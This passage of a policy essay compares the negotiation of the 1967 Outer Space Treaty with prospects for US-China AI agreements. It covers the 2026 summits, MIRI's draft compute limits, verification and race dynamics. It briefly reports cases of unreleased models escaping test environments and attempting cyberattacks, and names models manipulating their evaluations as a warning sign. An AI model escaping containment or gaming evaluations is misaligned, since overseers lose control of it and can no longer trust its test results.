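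Liberia's president, William Tubman, called for a moratorium on space exploration of up to ten years, but neither space power took up the idea. Developing countries had far more influence over tracking stations, because the Soviets needed their territory. Buono regards their role as evidence that the treaty was more than a bargain between two powers. Their role could also have made the negotiation fail, since the one issue on which countries other than the two powers had real leverage caused the longest delay.

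### Was it an easy treaty because it did so little?

Critics made this charge at once. The Chicago Tribune observed that no "wars of liberation" were brewing on Jupiter, and the New York Times thought the benefits "more psychological than practical". Johnson called the treaty the most important arms control development since the test ban. A commentary from the time, reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), called this a safe claim because there had been virtually no other arms control developments in that period.

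Later sceptics went further, as Buono recounts. The historian Walter McDougall judged the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way to keep weapons out of space. The political scientist Everett Dolman saw it as a "slick diplomatic maneuver" that bought time for the United States and checked Soviet expansion. Many scholars believe that neither power would have signed if weapons in space had been practical.

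The historian Hal Brands gives the treaty more credit, arguing that it created an atmosphere in which more ambitious agreements became possible, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later limits on strategic missiles. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The State Department's briefing for the October meeting shows that the two governments were already bargaining over non-proliferation before they finished the space treaty, so the same wish to reduce tension could have produced both.

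Buono finds both accounts incomplete. He writes that the treaty came at the end of a decade of legal argument about keeping war and colonialism out of space, and that it was opposed both by supporters of military space programmes and by critics who wanted stricter rules. He accepts that it did little to slow the development of conventional space weapons, but he thinks that later opponents of such weapons could appeal to it and that rivalry might have gone further without it. He acknowledges that this last claim is speculation, but so is the sceptics' claim that nobody would have signed a ban on a useful weapon.

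The sceptics are more convincing about why the treaty was negotiated quickly. States can agree much faster on a ban that nobody currently wants to break than on one that requires them to dismantle something. The first kind of ban can still be worth having, and Buono notes that no state has violated the one on nuclear weapons in space.

### The gaps in the treaty

On 25 January 1967, two days before the signing, the Soviet Union carried out its first fully successful test of a fractional orbital bombardment system, a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead part of the way around the Earth and then drop it out of orbit. It could approach the United States from the south to avoid the radars that faced north. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, revealed the programme that November and argued that it did not breach Article IV, because the missile did not complete an orbit and the tests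 carried no nuclear warheads.

Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought the breach was clear. The White House preferred to treat the weapon as a kind of long-range missile and avoid an accusation it couldn't prove. The Soviets stopped testing in 1971. A 1991 Russian military report attributed the programme's slowdown to the lack of an effective American missile defence, which had removed much of the need for a surprise route, and did not credit the treaty.

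The treaty left conventional weapons in orbit legal, along with weapons fired at satellites from the ground. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, scattering debris through nearby orbits, and critics found little in the treaty to cite against the test. Article IX includes a duty to consult but sets no limit on debris.

The negotiators postponed other subjects openly. In Resolution 2222, the General Assembly asked COPUOS to keep working on rescue and liability, which the treaty covered in one short article each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Agreement on Assistance and Return of Astronauts and Space Vehicles* (1967) records that the Americans wanted to finish the liability agreement first and the Soviets the rescue agreement. The Rescue Agreement opened for signature in April 1968 and entered into force that December. The Liability Convention followed in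 March 1972 and entered into force that September.

Liability took longer to settle because the delegates had not agreed whether it should depend on fault. Article VII makes a launching state "internationally liable" for damage, and in 1966 Rao asked whether this meant "absolutely" liable, even without fault. Australia answered that absolute liability would need exceptions, and the delegates moved on. The 1972 convention settled the question by making a state absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but liable for damage in space only if it was at fault.

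Mining was even harder to settle. The French delegate understood the freedom to "use" space to include extracting minerals from the Moon, while the Belgian delegate noted an interpretation of Article II that ruled out private property there. Delegates approved Article II in minutes without reconciling the two views. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle the question by declaring the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and promising an international system to govern their exploitation. It entered into force in 1984, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined.

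## Whether the conditions of 1966 hold for the United States and China on AI

The conditions of 1966 partly hold for an agreement between the United States and China on principles for AI. They do not hold for an agreement on verified limits, which would require both countries to stop things they already do and to agree on inspection at the outset.

| Condition in 1966 | Principles agreement on AI | Verified-limits agreement on frontier AI | Confidence |
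|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the text existed | Partly: a few shared statements, none binding | No: no shared limits or definitions | High, because the texts are public |
| Both governments wanted to show they could cooperate | Yes, for now | Weakly: neither leader has publicly proposed a treaty with limits | Medium, because motives are hard to observe |
| The Moon landings set a deadline | Weakly: urgency without a date | Weakly, and progress also raises the price of stopping | Low |
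| Neither side gave up much | Yes, if the duties stay general | No | High |
| Hard subjects could wait | Yes | No: verification is the hard subject | High |

### What both governments have already endorsed

The negotiators of 1966 took most of their articles from the 1963 Declaration, which had already set out duties for states. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have no text as useful to draw on. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote: an American one in March on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity. Each government supported the other's text. But both resolutions leave out military AI, and they mostly encourage states to share knowledge and develop safeguards.

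Two other texts deal more directly with the dangers an AI treaty would address. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A year later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

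The Lima statement is the closest counterpart to Resolution 1884, the 1963 call to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. It is short, concerns the worst weapons, and rules out something neither government had announced any plan to do. Diplomats could probably turn it into a treaty article within weeks, but it would be hard to verify because each country would have to open its nuclear command system to the other.

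None of these texts limits computing power or model capabilities, and none defines frontier AI precisely enough to enforce such a limit. Negotiators of an agreement on verified limits would have to write its central articles from scratch.

### The summits of 2026

President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. Shortly before that visit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda.

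The Washington summit produced a forum for talks and a plan for a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. The official American summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is nearly identical to the Chinese one. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese summary calls it AI.

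The summit set no limits on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was also unclear which incidents would call for a warning. Analysts cited in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) still thought the steps were important because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

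Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel again in a November speech, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the next talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary listed neither subject. As of 17 November, the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what should follow a warning.

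Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. In that account, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one confirms it. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

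By 5 December, 200 days after China announced the agreement to talk, the United States and China had a forum, a plan for a warning channel and an understanding on military AI. In 1966, Washington and Moscow had a complete treaty text 215 days after Johnson's first statement. The comparison is a little unfair, because Johnson began by proposing a treaty, while Trump and Xi only agreed to talk. But it shows how much the speed of 1966 depended on both governments wanting a treaty from the start. The Soviets submitted a full draft less than six weeks after Johnson spoke, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing has published a draft on AI.

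The wish to show cooperation matches 1966 more closely. Both leaders have endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that appears in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, officials discussed AI cooperation as a possible "deliverable", according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The space treaty served a similar purpose in the autumn of 1966. Leaders who need something to announce at a summit tend to choose what officials can finish in time, which favours principles over limits.

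This motive may not last. The September summit left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say those restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington threaten the détente.

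### A deadline without a date

A crewed Moon landing was a single event that everyone could recognise, and in 1966 both governments expected it within a few years. AI has no such event, because developers disagree about which capability would be decisive, and a government might not know that a rival's laboratory had reached it.

Recent incidents have created some urgency. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), describes several cases in which unreleased models escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Such incidents can put AI on a summit's agenda, but they don't set a deadline for an agreement. Summits provide dates to aim for, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December, but if negotiators don't finish in time for one summit, they can wait for the next.

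In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, which could substitute for a date. These might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or unusual jumps in computing use. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. This would give negotiators something to aim for, but they would first have to agree on the signs, and the first sign is already partly visible. Wagman notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pointed to accelerating AI-assisted AI development.

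Expected progress could also make a deal harder. The Outer Space Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from claiming territory on the Moon, but it did not slow their race to get there. A principles agreement on AI could work the same way, by requiring warnings about accidents and human control of certain weapons while companies kept building better models. A verified-limits agreement would have to slow or stop the race, and a country that thinks it is close to a decisive advantage would give up more by stopping.

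How governments would weigh these pressures is mostly guesswork. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen suggest that competition is the stronger pressure for now. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### What each side would give up

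A pledge on nuclear launch decisions would restrict the two governments little, because neither is known to want an AI to make those decisions. The Shenzhen understanding might restrict them more, depending on its wording. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first wording could cover every target a drone selects, while the second might affect very little if each government decides for itself what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

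Any limit on frontier AI low enough to matter would require the United States and China to give up a lot. As first published in November 2025, MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The United States gave up little when it agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. But under MIRI's draft, AI companies in both countries would have to abandon their main business, and the armed forces could not expect better models from them.

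Salib reports that the leaders of three of those companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for a slower pace this autumn, which could weaken commercial opposition in the United States. Wagman acknowledges that people may reasonably suspect leading companies of wanting a slowdown for competitive reasons, though she finds the suspicion harder to sustain after a recent resignation at Anthropic and the latest incidents. Amodei's proposal includes action among companies, governments and eventually China. An American firm that supports a worldwide slowdown may still oppose one that leaves Chinese firms free to continue.

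### What MIRI's draft would have to settle

Negotiators could leave verification vague in the Outer Space Treaty because there was almost nothing on the Moon to inspect. MIRI's draft AI treaty shows how much negotiators would have to decide if the parties wanted limits they could check.

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. The draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 16 of them perform roughly 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and would take about five years to reach the prohibited total of 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is so low because a hidden cluster a hundred times larger would reach that total in less than three weeks.

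Monitors would then have to establish what the declared chips were doing. The draft allows training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision, and people could keep using existing models. Inspectors would need to tell permitted use from prohibited training without learning commercial or military secrets. Because they would be visiting data centres on home soil rather than stations on the Moon, the test-ban talks, which stalled over inspections, are a closer precedent than the Outer Space Treaty.

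The limit would also have to change over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. MIRI's draft lets a technical body adjust the thresholds, and it restricts research that would make training much more efficient. Governments would therefore have to accept limits they haven't seen yet. Restricting research would also require a definition of dangerous research and some way to detect it, perhaps through interviews and protection for whistleblowers. The Outer Space Treaty contains nothing comparable to either measure.

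Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad, which the new American chip restrictions cover, so a limit that applied only inside the United States and China would be easy to avoid. The countries that host those centres would therefore gain the kind of influence that the hosts of tracking stations had in 1966.

Governments could postpone some of this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The two countries could also agree to study verification together before setting any limits. But that would be an agreement on principles and a programme of work, and concluding it quickly would not mean that limits would follow soon.

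### Rational restraint and the fear of second place

The best case for a deal starts from self-interest. Martin and Kelly argue from game theory that mutual restraint is rational for each state. Such an argument depends on how dangerous each government thinks it would be to win a race. Suppose a government gives a score of 4 to mutual restraint, 3 to racing alone, 2 to a race between both and 0 to holding back while the other races. It prefers mutual restraint because it thinks even winning is too dangerous. If it thought the danger small, it would score racing alone above 4 and prefer to cheat.

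Even a government with these preferences might race. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint scores 4*q* on average, and racing scores 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is better only when *q* is greater than two-thirds. The scores are invented, but with any similar set, a government that wants mutual restraint still needs some assurance that its rival will comply.

Wagman argues that this assurance need not come from trust. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that each side prefers to comply. She also limits the subject. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI, but neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon. Her proposal shares one advantage with the Outer Space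 Treaty, since countries may find it easier to restrict an activity before they depend on it. But she still needs a way for each government to know what is happening inside the other country's laboratories, and that is the part most likely to take years.

Salib and Goldstein think China will reject a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI development to obtain one that restrains both countries. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If both accounts are right, the United States will negotiate only while it is ahead, but China will not accept a deal that makes that lead permanent.

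China has reason to refuse an AI treaty that freezes both countries at current levels, because it would preserve the American lead. A common cap well below those levels, as in MIRI's draft, would remove much of that lead, so the United States has reason to refuse it. In the Moon race, by contrast, neither government could be sure of winning, so equal rules did not obviously favour either side.

Unequal powers can agree on arms control, but the weaker side has to get something in return, and working out what that would be takes time. Some sceptics argue that arms control has worked only between equals. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States alone had nuclear weapons, and the first agreement to limit strategic missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly treats five nuclear powers differently from everyone else, and in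 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than Britain or the United States, though it resented the ratio and withdrew in the 1930s.

### Would greater fear make governments faster?

An advocate of a quick treaty could accept all these differences and still argue that AI is more frightening than the Moon was. Few people in 1966 thought that going without a space treaty might lead to human extinction. Leaders who believed that about AI might agree to sacrifices and inspections that Johnson and the Soviet leadership never had to consider.

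Fear has sped up agreement before. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline within eight months and signed the test ban within ten. But the hotline did not limit any weapons, and the test ban left out underground tests, the part that needed inspections. Events in 2026 have so far been similar. Alarm about AI put it on the summit agenda, and the clearest result was a warning channel that, as Berkowitz notes, some people compare to the Cold War "red telephone".

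Frightened governments could also pause the training of large models before they negotiate a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted until the Soviets resumed testing in September 1961. A pause in training could begin just as quickly, but it would be harder to monitor, because other countries can detect a large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere but might not detect a training run inside a data centre.

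Leaders who fear that nobody can control advanced AI have a reason to stop together, but those who fear the other country's AI have a reason to build faster, which is the conclusion Bessent drew the day after the Shenzhen meeting. Guest's four-year forecast already assumes that governments are alarmed enough to seek an agreement seriously. Greater fear could shorten that time, but mainly by making leaders willing to accept inspectors sooner. Engineers would still have to develop reliable ways to check how chips are used, and the two governments would have to agree on where the inspectors may go.
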